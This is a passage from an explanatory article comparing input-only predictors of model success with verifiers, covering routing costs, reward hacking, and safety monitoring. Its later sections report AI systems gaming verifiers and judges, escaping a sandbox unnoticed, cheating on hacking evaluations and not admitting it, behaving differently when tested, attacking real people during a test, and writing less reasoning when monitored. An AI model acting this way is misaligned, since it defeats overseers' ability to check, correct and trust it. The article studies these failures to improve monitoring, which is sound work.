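The researchers tested 11 models, with 0.9 to 120 billion parameters, on medical questions, factual questions, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university-level exams. Without help, the smaller models typically predicted their grades no better than random guessing, and sometimes worse. The larger models did better, particularly those that reason before answering.

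Two kinds of help improved the small models' predictions. One was a "report card" in the prompt, which listed the model's most common grade on each set of questions. The other was fine-tuning on past grades, which raised average prediction accuracy by 52 percentage points for a model with 1 billion parameters, 24 points for one with 3 billion and 7 points for one with 8 billion. It made no overall improvement for the smallest model.

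These gains may overstate how useful the predictions would be for routing. The test questions came from the same five sets as the report cards and training data, so a model could often predict its grade by recognising the type of problem, as some external assessors can. Ashley and colleagues call their work a feasibility study. They did not test a complete routing system, so they did not measure any savings.

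A report card adds many tokens to every prompt, and shortening it made the predictions worse. Fine-tuning requires either storing a second version of the model or accepting worse answers from a single version.

To compare routing with checking first, suppose a small model costs 1 cent per request, a large one 10 cents and a verifier 1 cent. The large model solves everything the small one does and half of the rest. The gate and verifier have the same error rates as before, the gate costs almost nothing, and nobody checks the large model's answers.

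| Method for 1,000 requests | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | $10 | 600 |
| Gate sends low-scoring requests to the large model | $27 | 692 |
| Small model answers, and rejected answers go to the large model | $58 | 760 |
| Gate first, then verifier on the small model's answers | $59 | 778 |
| Large model only | $100 | 800 |

The gate is the cheapest way to improve on the small model, at about 19 cents per additional correct answer. Checking the small model's answers finds more of the failures, but the operator pays for an answer and a check before calling the large model. If a verifier is already in place, adding the gate costs less than a dollar and produces 18 more correct answers. The gate sends the large model some requests for which the verifier would have accepted a wrong answer from the small model, and the operator doesn't pay for small-model answers to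 those requests.

### The cost of labels

An input-only predictor also has an upfront cost, because it learns from graded answers by the subject model. Suppose each graded answer costs as much as an ordinary run and check. The gate in the example saves 19.3% of that amount per request. Some of the single-model assessors described earlier used 3,000 graded answers, and recovering that cost would take about 15,500 requests, or more if we count the good answers lost when the gate rejects requests. A shared assessor needs 100 graded answers for a new model, which would take about 520 requests to recover.

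An operator who already runs a verifier can use its verdicts as labels, although the predictor will also learn the verifier's mistakes. Labels can also come from the subject model's own training, as they did for CoCal. Ni and colleagues took 14.2 hours on one processor to generate as many new answers as CoCal used, and 15 seconds to train the small network.

Labels cost much more when people have to supply them. For the personal-assistant tasks, two people graded every requirement with access to the full record of the agent's work, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements.

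Unit tests need no graded answers from any model. Someone has to write them for each task, but the same tests work for every model that attempts it. The work of writing tests therefore grows with the number of tasks, while the work of collecting labels for a predictor grows with the number of models.

A trained verifier can often be used on new models. In the LiLaVe comparison, for example, the two trained scorers worked on Llama's answers after learning from other models' answers. Kang and colleagues also reused labels across models, training verifiers for agents with 4 and 27 billion parameters on comparisons of the 9-billion-parameter model's actions. Success rose from 38.8% to 43.9% for the smaller agent and from 71.1% to 76.2% for the larger one, though only the larger agent's gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

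### How quickly a predictor goes out of date

The best available measurement of how well a predictor works after its model changes comes from CoCal, which reads finished answers. Ni and colleagues saved Qwen3-8B after 40, 80 and 120 steps of training and tested CoCal networks from one stage on answers from another, without retraining them. AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893, compared with 0.896 for the final network on the final model. The model changed noticeably between steps 40 and 120, with its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rising from 39% to 47%.

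The networks transferred less consistently to later versions of a model that were trained by a different method, which added written reasoning about confidence after each answer. Ni and colleagues suggest that this training changed the model's activations more. Switching to another model can make a probe unusable. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation vector and Qwen3-14B has 5,120, so a probe built for one cannot take the other's activations as input.

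Ni and colleagues did not repeat the test with the early version of CoCal. An input-only predictor may go out of date faster than an answer checker because it estimates the model's success rate on a request, which changes when the model improves. A contradiction in an answer, by contrast, is a sign of error whichever model wrote it.

In the gate example, suppose the operator replaces the model with one that also solves half of the requests the old one failed on, spread evenly. The old gate still rejects the same 193 requests, but the new model would have answered 101 of them correctly, compared with 9 for the old model. The gate now saves money overall only if a good answer is worth less than about twice the cost of a run and check, compared with 21 times for the old model.

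The operator might not see the problem in its records, because rejected requests produce no answers to grade. Accuracy on the accepted requests would rise from 73% to 87%. The operator has to run the model on a random sample of rejected requests to find out what the gate is turning away, and pay for those answers as well.

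## Which approach is easier to mislead?

A subject model's answer can mislead a verifier, but not an input-only predictor, which sees only the request. A user can mislead the predictor more easily, because the request is its only evidence. Both approaches can also fail if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use, but the predictor is more exposed to this because it estimates what the model will do from what the model did before.

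Pacchiardi and colleagues barred PredictaBoard's predictors from using the subject model's outputs, partly to protect them from manipulation by that model. Whether this works depends on what the predictor reads and where its training labels come from.

### How a verifier's blind spots spread

Suppose a model writes 100 versions of the booking program, and the unit tests include no booking nested inside another. Thirty programs are right. The tests accept those 30, along with 10 wrong programs that have the end-date bug, and reject the other 60. If the operator releases only accepted programs, accuracy rises from 30% to 75%, but every wrong program that reaches a hotel has a bug that the tests can't detect.

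Training against the tests has a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The table shows two possible results.

| Programs out of 100 | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Share of wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 10 | 60 | 86% |
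| Rejected programs disappear | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Accepted errors take over | 18 | 72 | 10 | 12% |

In the second row, the model has improved, but the tests can no longer find its remaining errors. In the third row, the average reward has risen from 0.40 to 0.90 while accuracy has fallen from 30% to 18%, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when wrong answers that the verifier accepts come to dominate. If p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, accuracy is p(1 − q), assuming the verifier accepts every right answer. The reward depends only on p, so it does not keep q low.

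Moya and colleagues identify two effects on q. First, accepted errors contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so training reinforces common errors more. Second, a change that favours right answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. For example, learning to write simple code might help the model pass the tests, but the simplest code that passes may ignore nested bookings. This second effect can also reduce the share of errors.

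To test how much reward and accuracy can differ, the team trained a 500-million-parameter model to replace the digits in a sequence according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had designed the task to be easy to hack and had taught the model to copy the hint in some of its answers, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a gap occurs in practice.

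They also prove that no one can detect the problem from the verifier's own records, because those records would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Someone has to check some of the accepted answers by another method. When the team checked a quarter of the accepted answers this way and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers to test prompts were correct.

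### Measurements of training against verifiers

The best-known early evidence concerns human reviewers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on rewards designed to imitate human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

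| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False accepts before training | False accepts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Their faulty programs could also pass every test the reviewers wrote, even though the reviewers wrote those tests after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled reviewers far less often.

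More recent studies have measured the same effect with automatic verifiers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and science questions. A second model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to mark as met and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

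With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the wrongly credited share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions, such as marking a criterion as met when the answer covered only one of its two parts.

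Part of the problem remained even with a better verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. Judges that used the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness.

Agents can exploit verifiers through their actions too. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its actions with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. The strings overwhelmed the language model judging the agent's work, and the judge accepted failed attempts. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

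### Which flaws a model finds

A flaw in a verifier does no harm during training if the model never produces an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a model will exploit first from what they call exposure:

exposure = N × (share of answers with the pattern) × (chance that the judge accepts it),

where N is the number of answers per training step, 256 in their experiments. If 3% of a model's answers have one pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, training rewards about 4.6 of them per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers earns only 2.3 rewards per step, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The first pattern should therefore take over first, although the judge is better at catching it.

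The patterns were 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer, such as a single bracket, that some judges mark as correct. Lyu and colleagues first taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to produce them occasionally, then trained it on mathematics problems with a language model as the only judge. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit at least one pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-accept rate in only six.

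Without the preliminary lessons, the model produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 and didn't learn to exploit the judge within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a nonsense answer that the judge accepts may be the only answer to a prompt that earns any reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that training can either amplify or suppress a verifier's errors. In those experiments, the verifier accepted certain wrong answers by design, and the researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the false-accept rate fixed. An operator therefore can't work out the damage from a verifier's error rate alone.

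### Evading a verifier on purpose

Reward alone can produce all of these results, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested what happens when a model tries to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can do. A monitor read the model's actions but not its reasoning.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the least protected sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes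 that needed the most complicated actions.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in their technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

An input-only predictor might have flagged these runs before they began, because the researchers had asked the model to escape. It would have no such clue if a model tried to escape during an ordinary task.

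### Why a text-only score exerts no pressure

If a developer used a text-only score s(x) as the reward, every answer to prompt x would earn the same amount. The model's expected reward on that prompt would be

Σₒ P(o | x) s(x) = s(x),

because the probabilities of all possible answers o add up to 1. No change in the model's answers can raise this number. With a verifier, the score depends on o, so the model can earn more by making high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not they are right.

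The training method that Lyu and colleagues used subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each answer's reward. If a text-only predictor gives all eight answers to the booking request a score of 0.6, each answer's reward becomes zero, and the model learns nothing from them. Pacchiardi and colleagues' claim therefore holds in this case. But the score is immune to misleading answers only because it carries no information about the answers, so training on it can't help the model write correct ones either.

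The subject model can still mislead a text-only predictor indirectly, through the labels in the predictor's training data. In the third row of the table of booking programs, the tests accept 90% of the programs, but only 18% are right. A predictor trained on those test results would give booking requests a score of about 0.9, misled by the model's errors even though it never read a program. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using assessors to flag prompts that tend to produce convincing but invalid answers. That could work only if the training labels marked those answers as invalid.

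The protection is also weaker when the subject model writes part of the input, such as its earlier replies in a conversation or the notes it keeps while working as an agent. A predictor that scores each new step then reads text by the model it is judging, and the model could learn to write replies that raise the scores of later steps. The operator can avoid this by scoring only the original request, but the prediction then doesn't reflect anything that has happened since.

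### Why the protection is weaker for probes

A pre-answer probe reads activations, and the subject model computes these from its own weights. The score is

s = w·h(x, θ),

where h is the activation vector, θ stands for the model's weights and w for the probe's. A user's prompt can stay exactly the same while training changes θ, and with it the score.

Using a probe's score as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning does not push the model towards any particular answer, because every answer to a prompt gets the same score. The score can become misleading if a developer adjusts the model's weights directly to raise it, or trains several versions of the model and keeps the one that scores highest. Either method could favour a model whose activations have moved along the probe's "correctness direction" without its answers becoming more accurate. The answers might not change at all, because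 later layers could compensate for the shift.

A developer can reduce this risk by never using the probe's scores for training or for choosing between models, and by testing the probe on fresh answers after each update.

Probes can also miss errors that differ from the ones researchers used to test them. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had detected deliberately planted faulty code with an AUROC of 0.993. It did little better than guessing on the errors that their own training had produced, even after they tried to improve it. Their probe was a verifier, because it read activations on finished answers, but a pre-answer probe's high score on artificial failures may likewise not carry over to failures that arise in training.

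A model that states its chance of success in words has even more control, because it writes the estimate itself. If a developer rewarded high estimates without checking them against results, the model could get the reward by always writing a high estimate. CALIBER avoids this by rewarding estimates for matching the model's actual success rate.

### How a request can mislead

The user controls the text that an input-only predictor reads. This matters a great deal for safety, because someone who wants harmful help has a reason to make the request look routine. It matters little when users only want a correct answer, since they gain nothing if the predictor accepts a request that the model then fails to answer correctly.

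Rewording can mislead a predictor in two ways. It can change the score while the model's behaviour stays the same, for example when a harmful request contains words that the predictor has learned to associate with harmless ones. It can also change the model's behaviour while the score stays the same, an error that an honest user can cause by accident. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can lead to very different results, which limits how well predictors can anticipate them.

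A verifier can still examine what the model produced, and working malicious software is malicious however innocently the user asked for it. Suppose a gate has a 10% chance of letting through each new wording of a harmful request, independently of the others. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the model complies with every request that gets through and a verifier then catches 80% of the harmful outputs, the chance that at least one reaches the user falls to 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who learns from each refusal would do better.

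A user can also try to mislead the verifier, for instance by asking for the output in a form the verifier reads poorly. The model then has to produce output that is useful to the user but looks harmless to the verifier, which is harder than rewording a request. Some harms don't show in the output. The same chemistry explanation can be safe to give a student and dangerous to give someone else, so the verifier would also need to know about the user.

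An attacker with a copy of an input-only predictor could use it to test thousands of wordings in private, without running the subject model. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use predictions of harmful inputs to find a system's weaknesses. They expect the overall effect to be positive, because safety researchers can use the same predictions to fix those weaknesses before release.

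Tampering with the operator's instructions can also mislead a predictor that reads only the user's request. A chatbot usually receives these instructions in a hidden system prompt that comes before the request. If someone changes the system prompt so that the model inserts bugs into code, the predictor will give the same score as before. *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) describes a way to detect such changes without access to the model's internals. The method asks the model follow-up questions and trains a simple classifier on the probabilities of its replies. The classifier reliably distinguished a normal model from one whose system prompt told it to answer incorrectly or write faulty code. The method works because it collects new evidence from the model, which the predictor doesn't do.

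### When the model behaves differently in tests

Much of an input-only predictor's training data usually comes from tests. If the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, the predictor learns P(V = 1 | x, test), while the operator needs P(V = 1 | x, real use).

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, 凤凰网 reported that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The figure doesn't show whether the model changed its behaviour as a result, or how often it suspects a test in real use.

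Other evidence suggests that such suspicions affect what models do. In Anthropic's audits, a system that examined the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

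A model can behave worse when it thinks someone is testing it, although people often assume it will behave better. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026), the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A test record could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in real use.

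Test records can also overstate a model's abilities. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions. The models did not reliably admit this when asked. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of its published results. Without such a review, a task that a model solved by finding the answer online would count as a success, and a predictor trained on the results would predict success on similar tasks whose answers are not online.

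The studies above don't measure how this affects input-only predictors, so the effect described here is inferred from how they learn. Suppose a model acts safely on 99% of a certain kind of request in tests but on only 97% in real use. A predictor trained on the tests would lead the operator to expect 10 unsafe actions in 1,000 requests, when there would be 30. More test data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Checking the predictor on held-out test results wouldn't reveal the error, because those results come from the same conditions. The operator would need labelled results from real use, or from tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.

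This problem also affects verifiers that learn from test results, such as trained scorers, classifiers on activations, and language-model judges whose acceptance threshold comes from test answers. If the model makes different kinds of mistakes in real use, these verifiers may miss them. Unit tests and proof checkers examine the program or proof that the model has just written, so their verdicts don't depend on its past behaviour. But an operator who measures how many errors they miss in testing could still be wrong about how many they miss in use.

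A verifier that reads the model's reasoning has the additional weakness that it may have less to read once the model knows about it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored. Tests on agents that don't know about the verifier may therefore overstate how much reasoning it will have to read once they do.

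## What does the choice mean for safety monitoring?

A filter that detects harmful requests doesn't predict whether the model's output will be harmful. The model may refuse a harmful request, or do harm while carrying out an innocent one. Suppose a user asks a hotel's booking agent for another guest's home address, and the agent refuses. The request is harmful, but the output is safe. Another user asks the agent to delete duplicate bookings, and it deletes a real one. A perfect predictor of harmful outputs would allow the address request and block the clean-up, the reverse of what a perfect filter for harmful requests would do.

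The filter and the input-only predictor are easy to confuse because both read only the request. However, the filter is trained on judgements of the requests themselves, while the predictor is trained on how the subject model responded to them.

### Harmful requests and harmful outputs

Researchers often test safety judgements of requests and responses separately. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, evaluates a safety classifier on five benchmarks of requests and four of responses. Separate tests can't show how often a harmful request leads to a harmful response.

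*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. An operator who blocked all those prompts would therefore mostly block exchanges that would have ended safely. Some of these blocks would make no difference, because the user would have received a refusal anyway, but others would withhold a safe and useful answer.

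The same study measured how well classifiers identified harmful exchanges, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of cases that are harmful. Classifiers that read the response scored up to 0.885, compared with 0.05 to 0.51 for those that read only the prompt. Classifiers trained on full responses reached 85–95% of their final score after reading about a third of the response. A single language model supplied all the labels, including those in the test set, so part of the high score may come from learning how that model tends to label exchanges.

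A score that detects harmful requests can rank those that lead to harmful outputs below those that don't. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, built such a score from the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.803. But of 100 harmful requests, 27 led to harmful outputs, and the score tended to rank these 27 below the other 73. Its AUROC for predicting the outcome was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343).

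One likely reason is that a model tends to refuse requests it internally represents as harmful. A score computed from the same representation will then be highest for requests the model would have refused anyway. When Luo and colleagues set a threshold that blocked about 6% of harmless requests, the filter stopped 42.5% of the jailbreaks that would have failed but only 14.8% of those that would have worked. The filter still reduced the number of harmful outputs from 27 to 23.

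The model's internal state contained the information needed for a better prediction. When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same features but used the actual outcomes as labels, its AUROC was 0.930. On a different collection of prompts it was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words in the prompts. So a developer who wants to predict harmful outputs needs training labels based on the model's outputs, even if the predictor won't use those outputs when it runs.

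### Forecasting behaviour from the request

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on many prompts and recorded a behaviour, such as whether the model refused. They then trained a linear probe to predict that behaviour from the activations at the last input token, in layer 18 of 32, before the model began to answer.

The probe issues a forecast only when its confidence reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, Ashok and May used a separate validation set and a method based on conformal prediction, a family of techniques for putting limits on prediction errors. They looked for the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's forecasts were right. For example, if the probe is at least 80% confident about 300 of 1,000 validation prompts, and 270 of those forecasts are right, a threshold of 80% meets the target. In use, the system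 forecasts the model's behaviour for requests that reach the threshold and lets the model answer the rest as usual. If no threshold meets the target, the model answers every request.

In a test of whether the model would refuse malicious requests, the probes made confident forecasts for 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those forecasts were right. The model had instructions to refuse anything malicious, so a probe could do well simply by recognising malicious requests. The probes also forecast whether the model would decline to answer questions from two sets that included some with no answer. They made confident forecasts for 15% and 44% of these prompts, and again over 90% of those forecasts were right.

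Other behaviours were harder to forecast. When the model had to answer in a strict data format, the probes made confident predictions for just over 8% of prompts on two datasets and none on a third. Their accuracy fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target. The statistical guarantee assumes that future prompts come from the same mix as the validation set. Choosing a threshold because it reached 90% on a limited sample can also make the probe look slightly more accurate than it is.

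*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports in its published abstract that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. To judge whether such a system is practical, an operator would also need to know how many harmless requests it stopped.

The probes were near chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They were also somewhat less accurate when the output was long. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect an error that the model lacks the knowledge to recognise. Refusing is different, because it depends on how the model interprets the request. The failure doesn't extend to all questions, since the probes on trivia and code described earlier predicted correctness well above chance.

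An operator can also get some evidence from small models' draft answers without running the main model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* describes a system in which small models draft answers to the request and a safety classifier checks the drafts. The system missed fewer harmful requests than classifiers that check only the prompt. It relies on small models tending to fail on the same jailbreaks as the large one, so it would miss a harmful output that only the large model can produce.

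### Where developers place their classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers system used an input classifier to judge the request and a separate output classifier to judge the response as the model wrote it. The developers trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that including examples of allowed topics improved robustness by more than 40%, and that in early experiments, adding harmless topics that a previous version had refused too often reduced false alarms.

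That system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor at Anthropic, which replaces the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. The exchange classifier first judges the request and then reads the response together with it, because some responses look harmless on their own.

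The exchange classifier took more compute to run, so the team put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads to another check rather than a refusal. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe on activations that the model already computes.

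The table compares four versions. The last column gives the number of serious weaknesses that hired testers found while trying to get dangerous information about weapons.

| System | Compute (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
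| Cheap, then expensive exchange classifier | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The saving in compute is large and clear. The gain in robustness over the oldest system is less certain, because one weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019 per thousand.

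The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic in a month-long trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the full system flagged 0.05%. For escalated exchanges, the final score was a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's. In separate tests, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, probably because the two classifiers' scores were more similar to each other.

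In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the input alone. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Because these probes judge the request, they filter harmful requests rather than predict what Gemini will do.

The chosen probe raised a false alarm on 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, missed the same share of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the harmless security questions.

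A combined system used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining 8% or so of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because real attacks are very rare.

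### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a model receives one million requests and would produce 100 harmful outputs if nobody intervened. An input filter catches 90% of the requests that lead to these outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. An output check catches 95% of the harmful outputs and also wrongly flags 1% of the others.

Used alone, the filter catches 90 harmful cases but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, even though the filter sounds accurate. The operator can combine it with the output check by running the check only on requests that the filter flags and blocking the output if the check also raises an alarm. Alternatively, the operator can run both on every request and block the output if either raises an alarm.

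| Rule | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Output check alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Output check on flagged requests only | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Block on either alarm | 99.5 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

If a monitor checks answers only for flagged requests, it catches 90% × 95% = 85.5% of the harmful outputs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% × 1% = 0.01%. If it blocks on either alarm, it misses only 10% × 5% = 0.5% of the harmful outputs but flags about 2% of all traffic. At five minutes of human review per alarm, requiring both alarms creates about 15 hours of work per million requests, compared with nearly 1,700 hours when either alarm is enough.

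These figures assume that the filter and the check make independent errors on both harmful and harmless cases. In practice, they often err on the same cases. For example, a chemistry teacher's question may trigger the filter, and the correct answer to it may then trigger the output check. If the check raises a false alarm on 10% of the harmless requests that the filter flags, instead of 1%, false alarms rise from 100 to 1,000, and the share of alarms that are right falls from 46% to 8%.

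Shared misses mainly reduce the benefit of blocking when either the filter or the check raises an alarm. If the filter also misses all five harmful outputs that the check misses, this rule catches 95 harmful outputs, the same as the check alone, instead of 99.5. Checking only the requests that the filter flags would then catch 90 instead of 85.5, because the check would catch every harmful case among them.

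The 90% figure for the filter needs care because it refers to requests that lead to harmful outputs, whereas a developer may have measured the filter on harmful requests in general. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the filter caught only about 15% of the successful jailbreaks. At that rate, checking only flagged requests would stop about 14 of the 100 harmful outputs, even with a good output check, because the check would never be run on the other 85.

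An operator who can check every output avoids this problem. A probe that reads the whole exchange but needs little compute, like the one in Anthropic's system, comes close to checking every output, because it can escalate a case after the model has started to answer a request that looked innocent.

### When an agent's action can't be undone

An agent's actions may take effect before a verifier can check them. If a hotel's booking agent deletes a real reservation and emails the guest a cancellation, a verifier that reads the log an hour later can only report the mistake. The hotel may be able to restore the booking from a backup, but it can't unsend the email.

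A forecast made before the agent starts would come early enough to prevent harm, but it gives little information about a long task. Suppose a task takes 200 actions and each has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance of harm somewhere in the task is 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), and even a perfect forecast could give only that probability. It may be a good reason not to start the task, but the operator still wouldn't know which action to stop.

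The agent studies described earlier measured forecasts of success, not safety, so they don't show how well anyone can forecast a rare harmful action.

Checking each proposed action is a compromise between these two approaches. The agent writes a command, and a verifier reads it before the software carries it out. The verifier can examine the agent's output, but it still has to predict what the command will do. For example, it can see that the command would delete booking 4417, but to know whether that is safe, it also has to check the database for a duplicate of that booking.

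Frequent checks create more chances for false alarms. If a verifier wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt 87% of harmless 200-action tasks at least once. It would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per action to interrupt only 5% of these tasks. An operator can reduce interruptions by requiring a check only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions. With five such actions per task, a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 5% of harmless tasks.

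Such a rule can miss harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might copy the guest list into a folder, which looks routine, and later share the whole folder with an outside supplier. A verifier that reads only the sharing command may not have access to the folder's contents, so it also needs a record of the agent's earlier actions.

### An alarm has to come early enough

The usual scores for monitors don't measure whether an alarm comes in time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judging a finished response, detecting a failure under way, and warning before it begins. It studies a failure with a clear starting point, in which a model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it reaches the length limit.

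A rule that checked whether the response had reached the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, because every looping response reached it. But the rule could never give early warning, since it flagged a response only at the end. Probes on activations had very similar AUROCs, even though some warned much earlier than others.

The researchers then set each probe's threshold so that at most 5% of normal responses in a validation set raised an alarm. On Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, more than half of the first alarms on looping responses came before the loop began. The median alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before it. On Mistral 7B, most first alarms came after the loop had started. Loops are a mild failure, and a harmful action may come with less warning or none. Developers of agents should therefore measure how many alarms come before the harmful action, as well as how well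 the monitor separates good runs from bad ones.

### Stopping a run part-way

Monitoring an unfinished run also poses a statistical problem, because a threshold that gives few false alarms when a verifier checks once can give many when it checks after every step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to control the chance of ever stopping a run that would have succeeded, however many steps the run takes.

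The method works with any verifier that scores each step. It compares the scores so far with those of past runs:

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ).

S₁ to Sₜ are the verifier's scores up to step t, p₀ is how likely those scores are in runs that fail, and p₁ is how likely they are in runs that succeed. If p₀/p₁ is 6, the scores are six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a simple classifier for each step. If gₜ is the classifier's estimate of the chance of success and π is the share of all runs that succeed, then

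Mₜ ≈ (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π).

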